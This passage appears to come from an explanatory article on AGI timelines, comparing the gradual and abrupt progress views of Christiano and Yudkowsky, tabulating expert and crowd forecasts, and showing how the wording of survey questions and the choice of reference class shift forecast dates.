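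Researchers also disagree about whether progress will be gradual or sudden. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that slightly worse AI systems will have a large impact before any system has a huge one. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky, who argues that there will be no fire alarm for AGI, expects AI systems to have modest economic effects until one crosses a threshold, after which change could be too fast for anyone to respond.

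| View | What it expects | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trends lead to AGI | Horizons keep doubling and judgement follows | Judgement stays poor for years while computing power grows |
| Ideas are missing | Gains stay mostly in work that is easy to check | A system learns a whole new job by doing it |
| Continuous progress | Weaker AI transforms the economy before stronger AI exists | A huge gain in ability with no weaker version before it |
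| Abrupt progress | Modest economic effects, then very rapid change | Years of growing effects up to and beyond human level |

The history of technology favours Christiano, since large jumps are rare and first versions usually work badly. Yudkowsky can reply that the atomic bomb and the first non-stop Atlantic flight were exceptions. Around the start of 2022, Christiano gave about an 8 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, but it is mainly evidence about how fast AI is improving, because a fast, smooth trend would have produced the same result.

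### Forecasts and their definitions

Published forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives somewhat earlier dates than its authors' own medians.

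| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AI surpasses the best human programmers | March 2027, in the scenario |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a conversation test, two written tests and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests and also assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
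| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |

All the dates except the scenario's are medians. The institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does. This implies about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median is later than the date in the table.

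Wording can shift a forecast by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The answers were 69 years apart, even though machines that could do the first could also do the second. Both groups were drawn at random from the same pool, so differences in expertise cannot explain the gap. The answers were also unstable. A survey only a year earlier had put the date for "every task" at 2060. On Metaculus, a harder set of tests moves the forecast back by four years.

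Definitions explain less of the gap between Metaculus and the institute's panel. The panel's standard is demanding because it is broad, but it leaves out the physical work that the harder Metaculus question includes. Most of the remaining gap of 15 years or more probably comes from who answered and what they based their forecasts on. Forecasts that extrapolate time horizons put AGI years away, not decades. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR revised its data in January 2026, used this method and gave a median of three years, even with growth expected to slow. Comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals gives a much later date, and Davidson, who did this, estimated an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

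A simple calculation shows how far the reference class can move a forecast. Suppose two people agree that if AGI is mainly a matter of extending trends, it has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within six years. They also agree that if it needs a discovery, the chance is 1 per cent a year, or about 6 per cent in all. One thinks the first description is 80 per cent likely to be right, and the other thinks it is 20 per cent likely. Their forecasts are

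$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.06\approx65\%$$

and

$$0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.06\approx21\%.$$

Results on work that requires judgement would do more to settle their disagreement than another doubling on coding tasks, because both already expect the doubling. None of the forecasts in the table accounts for METR's November results, which showed faster growth on long tasks but no success at designing useful tests. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark scores suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, but those scores also come mostly from tasks with easily checked answers.
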